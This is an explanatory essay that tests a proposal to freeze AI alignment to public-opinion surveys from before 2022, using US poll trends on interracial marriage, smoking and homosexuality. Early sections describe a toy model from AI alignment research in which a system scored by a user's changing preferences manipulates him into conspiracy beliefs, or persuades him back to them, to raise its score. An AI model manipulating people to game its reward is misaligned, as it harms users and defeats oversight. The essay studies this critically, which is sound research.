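# What a freeze of public values in 1960, 1990 or 2005 would have locked in, and what that implies for 2022

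## How a past date can test a freeze of public values

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with what people want and value. One proposal is to take the public's values as surveys recorded them before AI could shape them, and hold AI systems to that record from then on. The candidate date is 2022, because OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT late that year and answers to later surveys may already carry the influence of such systems. Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* divides the digital world at the same point and compares it with 1945. After the first nuclear explosions that year, people who built radiation instruments looked for steel made earlier, most notably in sunken ships. Survey answers from before ChatGPT would be similarly uncontaminated. A frozen benchmark is a record of this kind that is kept unchanged as the standard for training or judging an AI system,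 and its freeze date is the date of its last answers.

A freeze of public values appeals partly on democratic grounds. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a paper on building public input into language models, argues that aligning AI with "public will" can help humanity control its own future. A freeze would align AI with the public will of a fixed date. An example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows the reason for fixing one. An invented user, Bob, does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores minus 100 by his present wishes, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at plus 100. If a system scores each moment by Bob's wishes at that moment, and plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it scores everything by his original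 wishes, its best policy is to leave him alone. The worry is that an AI system judged by current public opinion could likewise raise its score by changing that opinion. A frozen benchmark seems to prevent this.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) raises the familiar objection that if the ancient Greeks had built powerful AI systems, they might have given them many values that people today would find unethical. *ProgressGym* (2024), which proposes ways to train AI on the history of moral change, adds that moral progress such as the abolition of slavery has counteracted fixed values, and that current alignment methods do not account for change over time. Hendrycks and colleagues still want developers to control AI. They want its goals to change as people identify moral mistakes, but never to drift unintentionally. A defender of the freeze cannot give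 the same answer, because a freeze is meant to prevent later corrections.

The Greeks make a poor test, however, because there were no opinion polls. Historians know the views of philosophers and lawgivers but can only guess what share of the population agreed with them. The Greeks also lived so long ago that we can learn very little from them about a benchmark meant to last for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a more recent case in passing. They note that if AI systems had been trained in the 1960s, many people at the time would not have noticed the systems' moral defects.

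Pollsters recorded what samples of the public thought around 1960, 1990 and 2005. Much of the US record for the two later dates comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, repeating many questions in the same words. The record for 1960 is thinner and comes from scattered polls that predate the GSS. The three dates lie 62, 32 and 17 years before 2022, so they also give some idea of how a benchmark ages.

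### What a benchmark of public values contains

A benchmark of this sort consists of items, answer shares, a population and a date. An item is one survey question together with the share of people giving each answer. The population is the group whose answers were counted.

Researchers have already built such collections, though for a different purpose. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to family life. The questions come from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, each with about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents. The researchers used Pew's survey weights, which correct for over- or under-represented groups, to estimate the share of the US public, and of 60 groups within it, that chose each answer. *Towards Measuring the Representation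 of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar collection across countries, GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an international project that has repeated its questionnaire since 1981.

The choice of population can matter as much as the choice of date. One question in GlobalOpinionQA is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. In the United States 41% of respondents chose the economy, compared with 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia. A freeze of "the public's values" must therefore specify which public. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that an average over a country also hides the disagreement inside it.

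The date is also inexact. Pew carried out the 15 polls behind OpinionQA between April 2017 and July 2021, so the dataset has questions about coronavirus restrictions alongside questions about guns from nearly three years before the pandemic. A benchmark for 2022 would probably mix years too, since no single survey covers everything and its makers would have to fill gaps with data from neighbouring years.

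Neither dataset is a frozen benchmark in the full sense. Santurkar and colleagues built theirs to show developers and users whose opinions a model's answers resemble, and warned against treating it "as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They point out that a perfect match with public opinion may reproduce the public's biases. A freeze would treat a dataset of this kind as authoritative, which its makers declined to do.

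### The item score

To say how far a record has aged, one needs a measure of the distance between two sets of answers. Santurkar and colleagues define the alignment of two sets of answer shares as

alignment = mean over all items of ( 1 − W / (N − 1) )

where N is the number of answer options for an item, leaving out refusals, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of shares. That distance is the least effort it takes to turn one set into the other, counting the share of people moved times the number of steps they move along the scale. The largest possible distance is N − 1 steps, so the result always falls between 0 and 1, and 1 means identical shares.

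Counting the steps between answers distinguishes small differences from complete opposites. Suppose everybody in one survey answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. If everybody in a second survey answers "a fair amount", one step away, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If they all answer "not at all", three steps away, the score is 0. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would count both cases as total disagreement.

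With two answers the formula becomes very simple. N − 1 is 1, and the only way to turn one set of shares into the other is to move the difference across a single step. If p is the share answering "yes" in the first survey and q the share answering "yes" in the second, then

item score = 1 − |p − q|

Suppose a pollster asks whether shops should be allowed to open on Sundays. At the freeze date 30% say yes, and years later 75% do. The item score is 1 − |0.30 − 0.75|, or 0.55.

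That score measures only the size of the change. A rise from 50% to 95% also scores 0.55, and so does a fall from 75% to 30%, but only the Sunday case turns a majority against into a majority in favour. A report should therefore give the shares alongside the score. Averages need even more care. If 95 items out of 100 have not moved and the other five have fallen to 0.40, the mean is 0.97, which makes the benchmark look sound even though those five may be the ones that people later regard as moral failures.

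Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Durmus and colleagues use 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which does not depend on the order of the answers. Using base-2 logarithms, it gives about 0.61 on the Sunday item, while the other formula gives 0.55.

### The steps of the retrospective test

A retrospective test takes a past freeze date and compares its recorded answers with what the public said later. It has six steps:

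1. Pick the freeze date.
2. List what pollsters asked at or near that date, with the answer shares and the population.
3. Find later readings of the same items, in the same words.
4. Score the gap.
5. Ask whether a benchmark built on the old answers would have held opinion back, or would only have fallen behind it.
6. Ask by what standard the old answer was wrong.

The test can cover only what old surveys asked about. Pew follows events in the country and the world and picks topics relevant to the public, the media and policymakers. That is sensible for a pollster, but a benchmark made from the results is limited to the topics chosen that year. If nobody disputed a practice, the surveys may not have asked about it, and the test then can't score it, however bad the practice looks later.

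Both readings must use the same wording, because otherwise some of the gap between them may come from the questionnaire. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which argues against treating preferences as fixed targets, reviews evidence that people partly form their answers while answering. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when its results were given as survival rates, but not when the same results were given as death rates. Survey researchers have found similar effects from question wording and order.

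This requirement quickly reduces the number of usable questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the score of Santurkar and colleagues to several waves of the World Values Survey. It selected 144 opinion questions from the latest wave alone, but only 75 were common to the last three waves, and adding one more wave left 48. The further back the freeze date, the more the test must rely on a few long-running questions. These may not be typical, since pollsters have some reason to keep asking about what is changing and to drop what no longer divides people.

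### Lock-in and lag

A low item score shows that a benchmark would have gone out of date, not that it would have affected the public. In a case of lag, the record is out of date but opinion moves on regardless. Lag still does harm, because a system that follows the old answers will give people bad advice or treat some of them badly for as long as it runs. In a case of lock-in, a value stays in force because the system built on it prevents or reverses later change. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe two routes to lock-in: technology may perpetuate the values of one powerful group, or groups may get stuck in a poor equilibrium that withstands attempts to leave it.

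Now suppose the reverse of Bob's case, in which he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to reject them later, the best policy is to persuade him to believe them again, because his new preferences don't count. Asking him again periodically may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he can simply repeat his old preference. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

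They also show that the protection that makes a freeze attractive is incomplete, because serving fixed values can itself move people away from them. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one.

These are toy models of one user and one system, and nobody ran an AI system on the opinions of 1960. Whether a real frozen benchmark would have produced lock-in or only lag would have depended on how people used the system and how opinion was changing at the time. A benchmark that developers consult once a year as a check influences the public much less than one used to train the assistant in every classroom.

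Public opinion changes through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood, and through conversion, in which living people change their minds. On cohort replacement, Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values and that a society's values shift as new generations replace old ones. They also review ample evidence that people's views change during their lives.

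The item score does not distinguish conversion from cohort replacement. In a hypothetical population, 20% of the older two-fifths and 40% of the younger three-fifths approve of something, which makes 32% overall. The older group dies, and a new one of the same size grows up in which 70% approve. The total is now 52%, although no one has changed their mind. It would also be 52% if nobody had died and a fifth of all adults had switched from disapproving to approving. Both cases score 0.80. But a system defending the old answer would have to prevent conversion by keeping adults from being persuaded, and cohort replacement by reaching children before their views had formed.

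### What makes the old answer wrong

Showing that the older of two readings was a mistake takes more than showing that they differ. This is easier for items that mix values with beliefs about facts. *Chain of Alignment* calls this mixture "normative-empirical conflation" and separates the two, asking the public for objectives and using the best available expertise to work out which rules would achieve them. Someone who saw no need to restrict smoking in 1960 may have cared about health as much as anyone does now but known less about tobacco. New evidence can then show that the old answer was wrong by that person's own values. Where the disagreement is purely about values, the older answer is usually judged by later opinion, and the choice of that standard needs its own defence.

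One merit of using later opinion to judge a freeze at a past date is that AI had little chance to manipulate that opinion. Carroll and colleagues consider scoring an AI system by people's final wishes, on the grounds that wants generally become more refined with time, but object that this would leave the system free to manipulate people. Before ChatGPT, the public had no chatbot of comparable ability, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to past dates, though it applies more to the years after 2005, when recommendation algorithms had begun to choose what many people saw.

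## A benchmark set in 1960: interracial marriage and smoking

In September 1958 the US polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they approved or disapproved of marriage between "white and colored people". Only 4% approved, and 94% disapproved. Gallup did not repeat the question until 1968, so a benchmark frozen in 1960 would have taken its answer on interracial marriage from this poll. Joseph Carroll (2007), in *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages*, gives the series as far as 2007. By the time of Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), the two shares had changed places. The item score of the 1958 answer against the 2021 answer is

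item score = 1 − |0.04 − 0.94| = 0.10

| Year | Groups named in the question | Approve | Disapprove | Item score against 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | white and colored people | 4% | 94% | 0.10 |
| 1968 | whites and non-whites | 20% | 73% | 0.26 |
| 1978 | whites and non-whites | 36% | 54% | 0.42 |
| 1983 | blacks and whites | 43% | 50% | 0.49 |
| 1991 | blacks and whites | 48% | 42% | 0.54 |
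| 1997 | blacks and whites | 64% | 27% | 0.70 |
| 2007 | blacks and whites | 77% | 17% | 0.83 |

Gallup ranks the change among the largest in its history, so most items would have aged better than this one.

The question's wording changed over time. The wordings above come from the notes to Carroll's table, though the text of the same article gives "whites and non-whites" for 1958. "Non-white" also covers more people than "black". Under the strict rule of the retrospective test, these are three items. This matters little here, because most of the 90-point rise in approval took place while the wording stayed constant. Approval rose 16 points between 1968 and 1978 and 51 points between 1983 and 2021. The other 23 points fall in the gaps where the wording changed, and even if the new wording had caused all of them, the item score would be only 0.33.

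Someone who checked the 1958 answer against each new poll would have been slow to see a problem. In 1968 it scored 0.84 against the current answer, and the majority was still on the same side. More people disapproved than approved as late as 1983, and the 1991 poll was the first in which approval led. For about three decades, then, a benchmark updated with every poll would also have treated disapproval as the right answer, though by a shrinking margin. The mistake in that period was using majority opinion as the standard at all, and freezing it made a decisive difference only later.

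### Another question, another public

In January 1965, 19 states had laws against marriage between whites and blacks, including all 16 usually considered part of the South. Gallup found that month that 48% of adults approved of laws making such marriages a crime and 46% disapproved. Three years later, 72% said they personally disapproved of the marriages themselves. Gallup attributes the apparent contradiction to the difference between asking what the law should punish and asking what people like to see. The gap between the 46% who opposed the laws in 1965 and the 20% who approved of the marriages in 1968 suggests that roughly a quarter of adults disliked interracial marriage but didn't want to outlaw it.

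A benchmark containing the approval question would have frozen overwhelming disapproval of interracial marriage, and an AI system trained on it would have had reason to discourage an interracial couple who asked for advice. Answers to the legal question were nearly tied, so a system trained on a benchmark containing that question would have had no clear guidance on whether the state should prosecute the couple. Even if nobody today wanted a law against interracial marriage, the 1965 answer to the legal question would score 0.52, twice the score of the 1968 answer to the approval question. Whoever chose the questions in 1960 would therefore have determined much of what the freeze preserved, perhaps without noticing.

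The choice of population would have mattered just as much. On the 1965 question, 72% of Southern whites approved of the laws, compared with 42% of whites elsewhere. Nearly three in ten Southern blacks approved, compared with one in seven blacks elsewhere. When Gallup asked the approval question in 13 countries in 1968, the United States stood out for its disapproval. Only 21% disapproved in Sweden, 23% in the Netherlands and 25% in France. Opponents outnumbered supporters in Canada, Great Britain, West Germany and several other countries, but by much less than in the United States. A benchmark based on the views of the Swedish public in the 1960s would have needed far less correction on this point than one based on the views of the American public.

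The American average also hid a disagreement between racial groups. In 1968, 17% of white adults approved of interracial marriage, compared with 56% of non-white adults (Carroll's table labels the second group as black adults). The overall figure was 20% because white respondents made up roughly nine-tenths of the weighted sample. Most non-white adults, whom these laws set apart, thus approved 29 years before most of the whole population did. A benchmark that weighted the two groups equally would have recorded about 36%, a level the whole population reached only in 1978.

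A benchmark set in 1960 could not have revealed this gap. Gallup has no 1958 figure for black adults, and its figures for white adults that year are identical to the totals. The benchmark's designers therefore could not have weighed black Americans' views separately. Later users could have corrected the weighting if a survey had recorded both groups, but no one had collected the answers they would have needed.

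### Who changed their minds

Gallup's figures by age show how much of the later change was conversion.

| Age group | Approved in 1991 | 2002 | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 64% | 86% | 97% | 98% |
| 30–49 | 56% | 75% | 91% | 97% |
| 50 and over | 27% | 44% | 78% | 91% |

Everyone aged 50 or over in 2021 had been at least 20 in 1991, when no age group's approval of interracial marriage exceeded 64%. If none of these people had changed their minds, at most 64% of them would have approved in 2021, and probably fewer, since those over 60 in 2021 came from groups in which only 56% or 27% had approved. In fact 91% approved, so at least 27 in every 100 must have come to approve as adults. This calculation assumes that people who disapproved did not die much sooner than others of their age, and that immigration did not greatly alter the group. Sampling error could account for a few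 of the 27 points, but hardly all of them.

Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* (2011), which follows each age cohort from 1991 to 2011, also concludes that changing attitudes probably mattered more than changes in the makeup of the population. Approval rose by at least 30 points in every cohort and by 38 points in the population as a whole. But younger people, who approved almost unanimously, were also replacing older people, who had often disapproved.

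Broadly, cohort replacement contributed most of the change up to 1991, and conversion contributed most of the change after it. People aged 50 and over in 1991 had been at least 17 in 1958, so they were mostly the survivors of the public that Gallup polled that year. About 4% of that public had approved, and 27% of the survivors did in 1991. That is a real change of mind, but much smaller than the rise from 4% to 48% among all adults. The averages for 1991 imply that the over-50s were about a third of adults. If their approval had stayed at 4%, overall approval in 1991 would have been about 40% instead of 48%. Most of the 44-point rise therefore came from people who had been children or not yet born in 1958. Some of them may have changed their views as adults, but the figures do not measure this.

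### The ruling in Loving v. Virginia

The law changed well before majority opinion did. In June 1967, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Loving v. Virginia* that Virginia's ban on marriage between whites and blacks was unconstitutional, which struck down such laws nationwide. A year later, 20% of Americans approved of these marriages. Approval was 48% in 1994 and first passed half in the next poll, which found 64% in 1997, thirty years after the ruling.

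A judge who consulted polls in 1967 would have found the public heavily against interracial marriage, whether the polls were new or nine years old. But the case before the Court was about laws that made such marriages a crime, and the public was evenly divided over that in 1965. How far the Court was ahead of the public depends on which of these questions is used to measure opinion.

Approval rose by 16 points in the ten years to 1968 and by another 16 in the next ten, with no sudden jump after the ruling, though with so few readings a short-lived effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Nor did opinion change because most people came to have such a marriage in their own family. By 2013, 87% of adults approved, but Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* (2013) cites census figures of 167,000 black-white marriages in 1980 and 558,000 in 2010, still less than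 1% of all married couples.

### What the public believed about smoking

Gallup also asked about smoking around 1960, but its most regular question was about a fact, whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In May 1960, 50% said yes, 28% said no and 21% had no opinion, according to *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018). Only 34% thought that smoking was a cause of heart disease. A benchmark that stored the public's answers without separating beliefs from values would have frozen the doubt that smoking causes lung cancer along with the disapproval of interracial marriage.

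The claim that smoking causes lung cancer was widely publicized, but about half of the people who had heard it were not yet convinced. Leading journals had published evidence of a link in 1950. In two polls in 1954, 82% and 90% of Americans said they had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39% believed it. Three years later, 77% knew of an American Cancer Society report on smoking, a level of awareness that George Gallup called "a phenomenal figure in polling annals".

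The first major official report on smoking came in 1964. An advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, found that smoking was causally associated with lung cancer in men and was the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. The share of people who believed that smoking causes lung cancer was 53% in July 1963 and 62% in March 1964, soon after the report. It rose to 71% in 1972, 81% in 1977 and 94% in 1990. Blizzard (2004), in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, gives slightly different figures for some years, such as 41% for 1954, but the trend is the same.

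Measured by the share of all respondents who said yes, the 1960 answer scores 0.58 against that of September 1999, when 92% said yes. Santurkar and colleagues' formula leaves out people who refuse to answer. If people with no opinion are also left out, the yes share becomes 64% in 1960 and 94% in 1999, and the score rises to 0.70. But having no opinion on a question of fact is informative. *Trends in Public Beliefs, Attitudes, and Opinions About Smoking*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, advises counting "don't know" in the total when measuring what the public knows. A fifth of Americans were undecided about lung cancer in 1960, and leaving them out makes the 1960 public look better informed than it was.

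Behaviour changed more slowly than belief. Gallup's smoking rate, the share of adults who had smoked a cigarette in the past week, stayed between 40% and 45% from 1944 to 1972. In 1972 about seven in ten Americans accepted that smoking was linked to lung cancer, yet 43% of adults smoked. The rate then fell to about 28% in 1989, and Gallup's *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* reports a rate of 11% in July 2026. The official figures are close to Gallup's, although they count as smokers only people who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lifetime. *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (Stobbe, 2026) reports a fall from 42% of adults in the mid-1960s to 9% in 2025.

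Blizzard points out that the sustained decline began just after cigarette advertising ended on radio and television in 1971. From 1973 airlines had to provide nonsmoking sections, and that year Arizona became the first state to restrict smoking in public places. Blizzard argues that limits on marketing and on where people could smoke did more to reduce smoking than health education did. The timing alone cannot prove this, since people may also take years to act on a belief, and nicotine makes quitting hard. But it suggests that correcting people's factual beliefs is a slow way to change their behavior.

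### The claims of bystanders

Evidence about secondhand smoke came later. The Surgeon General first identified it as a health hazard in 1972, and concluded in 1986 that it causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy nonsmokers. Duch and colleagues report that 46% of Americans thought smoking was hazardous to nonsmokers in 1974, rising to 68% by 1984. They also report that 81% agreed that exposing nonsmokers to smoke was harmful in a survey that began in August 1986, and that later surveys up to 2000 mostly found similar shares.

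Many people objected to smoke well before this evidence existed. In a government survey in 1964, eight years before the Surgeon General named second-hand smoke as a hazard, 46% of adults found it annoying to be near someone who was smoking, and 52% wanted smoking allowed in fewer places. Some respondents may have been thinking of the smokers' own health, as the survey took place in the autumn after the report on lung cancer, but people can find smoke annoying without believing that it causes disease. By 1975, 63% found it annoying to be near a smoker and 70% wanted smoking allowed in fewer places.

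Comparing smokers with nonsmokers helps to separate factual beliefs from other attitudes. In 1975, 81% of smokers and 95% of nonsmokers agreed that smoking was harmful to health, a gap of 14 points. The gap was 29 points on whether to allow smoking in fewer places, which 51% of smokers and 80% of nonsmokers favoured, and 42 points on whether it was annoying to be near a smoker. The two groups largely agreed about the danger to smokers but disagreed about what smokers owed to the people around them. They may also have held different beliefs about second-hand smoke, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

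Most Americans accepted that second-hand smoke was harmful well before most supported banning smoking in restaurants. In 1987, about 80% regarded second-hand smoke as harmful. *Increased Support for Smoking Bans in Public Places* (Moore, 2005) reports that when Gallup asked that year about smoking in restaurants, only 17% chose a total ban, while 74% preferred separate smoking areas; the other option was no restrictions. Support for a ban rose to 30% in 1990, 40% in 1999 and 54% in 2005, and Gallup's *Americans Want Smoking Off the Menu at Restaurants* (2010) puts it at 59%.

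People did become more worried about how harmful second-hand smoke is. Duch and colleagues show that 36% called it "very harmful" in 1994 and 52% in 2001. This share hardly changed between 2001 and 2005, but support for a restaurant ban rose by ten points. Moore doubts that a sudden increase in concern caused the recent rise in support, and thinks it more likely that public culture followed the restrictions state and local governments were introducing. In a 2010 article, Gallup likewise found no clear link between the later opposition to smoking and greater fear for nonsmokers' health.

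Gallup thinks some of the increase in support for a total ban on smoking in restaurants came from there being fewer smokers to oppose it, but this can explain at most 6 of the 42 points between 1987 and 2010. In 1987, 7% of current smokers, 19% of former smokers and 23% of people who had never smoked favoured a ban. If the entire population had never smoked and had shared the 1987 views of people who never had, support would have been 23%, which is 6 points above the actual figure for that year.

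How much this change would have hurt a frozen benchmark depends on the scoring. If the scoring counts only whether people chose a total ban, the 1987 answer scores 0.63 against 2005. If it keeps all three options in order, from no restrictions through separate areas to a ban, the score is 0.79, because most of those who moved took only one step. The higher figure fairly reflects that few people in 1987 wanted smoking allowed everywhere, but it obscures the practical question the public had reopened, whether separate areas were enough.

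Wording makes an even greater difference for bans in all public places. In 1987 a Harris poll offered a total ban, separate sections or no regulation, and 23% chose the ban. A Gallup poll that year asked whether people would favour or oppose "a complete ban on smoking in all public places", and 55% were in favour. When Gallup later asked whether smoking in all public places should be "made totally illegal", support was only 39% in 2001, according to Gallup's *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Supports Public Smoking Ban*, and 31% in 2003, according to Riffkin's *Americans Favor Ban on Smoking in Public, but Not Total Ban*. It reached 59% in 2011. Without the wordings, these figures would suggest that Americans turned against public bans in the 1990s and then returned to them. Gallup's *Ban on Smoking in Public Retains Majority Support in U.S* adds that changes to the survey since 2011 rule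 out a strict comparison even with Gallup's earlier results.

Survey results on workplace smoking have the same problem. The National Cancer Institute's *1998-1999 Tobacco Use Supplement, Current Population Survey (TUS-CPS)* found that 68% of adults believed indoor work areas should be smoke-free, whereas Gallup found in September 1999 that 34% supported a total workplace ban. A benchmark frozen at the end of the 1990s could have recorded a large majority for or against smoke-free workplaces, depending on the survey used.

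Support for smoke-free places nevertheless rose steadily from 1992 to 2022, especially for indoor public spaces, according to UC San Diego researchers who combined 1.5 million people's answers about where smoking should be allowed. The university also describes how California prepared the public for a ban on smoking in bars in the late 1990s, using testimony from people who worked in them. The testimony drew attention to employees who, unlike customers, couldn't leave a smoky bar without losing their jobs. It was partly new information and partly a claim about whose interests should count.

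### Fixed values with up-to-date facts

A defender of a freeze could reasonably reply to the lung cancer example that a benchmark could fix the values of 1960 and let the facts change. *Chain of Alignment* proposes this separation of values from facts. An AI system would record that people in 1960 wanted to stay healthy, and would use the latest medical evidence to advise them.

This works well for advice to an individual smoker, since most smokers in 1960 presumably did not want lung cancer. By 1964 such a system could have relied on an official finding to warn a smoker of the danger, while almost half the public was still unconvinced. A system with frozen beliefs would still have presented the link as an open question in 1990, when 94% of the public accepted it.

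The proposal does require someone to decide when a fact has changed. If the system had waited for the public to be convinced, it would have been slow, because belief in the link between smoking and lung cancer passed 80% only in 1977. If it had acted on the first studies, it could have warned smokers from 1950, before any official body had weighed the evidence. The frozen survey doesn't determine which approach to use, so its makers would have to add a rule about whose judgement counts, which the public of 1960 had not voted on.

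Even with the right facts, the system would still have had to decide, for example, whether the law should stop adults from harming themselves. Public opinion on this moved little, and at times in the opposite direction from the evidence. The Surgeon General's 1989 report puts support for a complete ban on cigarette sales at about 30% in 1964 and 20% in 1981, though the wording of the questions varied considerably. In 1990, 14% wanted to make smoking illegal altogether, and in 2018, 25% did. Gallup suggests that Americans may be averse to total bans in general, or may remember the prohibition of alcohol. Fixed values with updated facts would have served fairly well here, because the public accepted that smoking kills but continued to think that adults should be free to smoke.

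Courtesy is different, because no medical discovery determines how much annoyance a person should tolerate. A smoker in 1964 could know that smoke annoyed a neighbour and still think it normal to light up, and the neighbour could put up with it. By 1987, 77% of adults thought that smokers should refrain from smoking around nonsmokers, up from 69% four years earlier. Among smokers, who had presumably long known that others disliked the smell, 64% agreed.

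Evidence on second-hand smoke strengthened the bystander's case, because harm is a more serious complaint than annoyance. But it did not settle how to weigh a small risk to one person against the convenience of another. In 1987, when the health evidence was widely accepted, 76% of adults ranked the right of nonsmokers to a smoke-free environment above the right of smokers to smoke anywhere, and 10% ranked the smokers' right higher. Yet only 17% that year wanted to ban smoking in restaurants completely. People could accept both the harm and the right and still think a separate section was a reasonable compromise, though many of them changed their minds over the next two decades.

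Here is how the scores changed on each kind of question. The earlier scores are the first available and are not all from 1960. The wording of the annoyance question also changed slightly.

| Question | Earlier share | Later share | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer | 50% (1960) | 92% (1999) | 0.58 |
| Being near a smoker is annoying | 46% (1964) | 69% (1986) | 0.77 |
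| Restaurants should ban smoking totally | 17% (1987) | 54% (2005) | 0.63 |
| Smoking should be illegal altogether | 14% (1990) | 25% (2018) | 0.89 |

Updating the facts would have corrected the first row, left the second almost unchanged, and helped with the third only if the benchmark also recorded how people weighed a bystander's health against a smoker's freedom. US pollsters began asking about the health effects of second-hand smoke only in the early 1970s, so a 1960 benchmark would probably have contained nothing on that point, or on other issues the public had not yet been asked about.

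Some answers are also hard to carry forward because they refer to the circumstances of their own time. The 52% in 1964 wanted smoking allowed in fewer places "than it is now". A system in 1990 that took "now" to mean 1964 would conclude that governments had already met the demand, while one that took it to mean 1990 would press for further restrictions, and would do so again after each new one. The Surgeon General's 1989 report notes a milder form of this problem, which is that the 70% of 1975 expressed more support for limits than the figures suggest, because some limits were already in place. Applying a frozen value of this sort requires interpretation, which is itself a judgement about values.

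It is less clear how much new facts would have changed views on interracial marriage. Gallup asked people whether they approved, but not why. Some of the 94% who disapproved in 1958 may have held false beliefs about race or about the children of such marriages, and might have answered differently with better information. Others may have thought that the races should live apart. No single finding marks a turning point in the poll results as the 1964 report does in the history of smoking, and an AI system could not tell from the recorded answers which new evidence should change them. A system that fixed the values of 1960 and updated only its facts could therefore have corrected its advice on cigarettes within a few years but kept its disapproval of interracial marriage indefinitely.

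## A benchmark set in 1990: homosexuality at the height of disapproval

Designers of a benchmark in 1990 would have had much better data than anyone had in 1960. Since 1973, GSS respondents had regularly rated "sexual relations between two adults of the same sex" on a four-point scale from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". Demo Memo's *Not wrong at all* (2022) puts the share answering "always wrong" at 73% in 1973, 76% in 1990, 46% in 2010 and 27% in 2021. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) reports the highest figure, 77%, for both 1987 and 1991. By 1993 the share had fallen to 66%. A benchmark set in 1990 would therefore have fixed the public's view when disapproval was at or near its peak, just before it began to fall.

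The General Social Survey's *What's New in 2024* warns that apparent changes in opinion since 2021 may come from new ways of collecting answers. It reports that interviews were face to face until 2018, the 2021 survey moved to the web because of the pandemic, and the 2022 and 2024 surveys mixed web, face-to-face and telephone answers. People may answer a question about sexual morality differently when no interviewer is in the room. But most of the fall in the share answering "always wrong" came before the switch. Downey, in *Political alignment and beliefs about homosexuality*, puts that share at 33% in 2018, and in 2022 it was 29%.

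NORC's *Gay and Lesbian People Experience Greater Acceptance Today Than 1985* (2024), which reports a separate survey from January 2024, found 24% answering "always wrong", though the survey replaced the option "not wrong" with "not an issue". It repeated questions from a 1985 Los Angeles Times poll in which 67% answered "always wrong". The GSS figure for 1985 was 73% with undecided people included, so two surveys asking nearly the same question in the same year differed by six points.

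### Freezes at 1973, 1990 and 1993

The table below compares three possible freeze dates with 2022. The shares are based on unweighted answer counts for the General Social Survey's *homosex* question and exclude people who gave none of the four answers. Calculated this way, the 1973 figure is one percentage point higher than Demo Memo's. One score groups together all answers except "always wrong", and the other keeps all four answers in order.

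| Year | Always wrong | Almost always wrong | Wrong only sometimes | Not wrong at all | Score against 2022, two answers | Score against 2022, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 74% | 7% | 8% | 11% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 1990 | 76% | 5% | 6% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1993 | 66% | 4% | 7% | 22% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2022 | 29% | 4% | 6% | 61% | – | – |

A freeze in 1990 would have aged about as well as one in 1973, but a freeze in 1993 would have scored 0.10 better. Disapproval in 1990 was only two points higher than in 1973, which is within sampling error, so freezing at the peak would have done little harm in itself. The main problem with a 1990 freeze is that it would have come just before disapproval began to fall.

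Treating the four answers as ordered hardly changes the scores here, though it made a large difference for restaurant smoking. The two middle answers together never drew more than about 15%, and almost all the growth was in "not wrong at all", at the far end of the scale.

Freezing values in 1993 instead of 1990 would not have changed the majority answer. Two-thirds of people with an opinion still said "always wrong" in 1993, and the share did not drop below half until 2010. A system that sided with the majority would have told a gay teenager much the same thing whether values were frozen in 1960, 1990 or 2005. The three-year delay would have mattered only if the system gave some weight to minority views, since the share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 13% to 22% between 1990 and 1993.

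The choice of year could have decided whether a benchmark showed more support for or opposition to legal same-sex relations. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Rights* reports 45% for legality and 39% against in 1982, 32% for and 57% against in July 1986, and 47% for and 36% against in October 1989. A benchmark set in 1986 would have locked in a majority against legality, while one set in 1982 or 1989 would have locked in a plurality in favor.

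Some of that swing may come from question order. In 1982 and 1989, but not in 1986, Gallup asked about legality after a question on equal job opportunities, which may have led people to answer more tolerantly. Question order cannot explain the later rise from 35% in 1988 to 48% in June 1992, because neither poll asked the job question first.

These answers also show that moral disapproval was much more common than support for a ban. In 1989, 71% of all GSS respondents said same-sex relations were always wrong, but only 36% of Gallup's respondents that year wanted them to be illegal. Roughly a third of adults must have thought same-sex relations were always wrong without wanting them banned, much as many people in the 1960s disapproved of interracial marriage but opposed laws against it.

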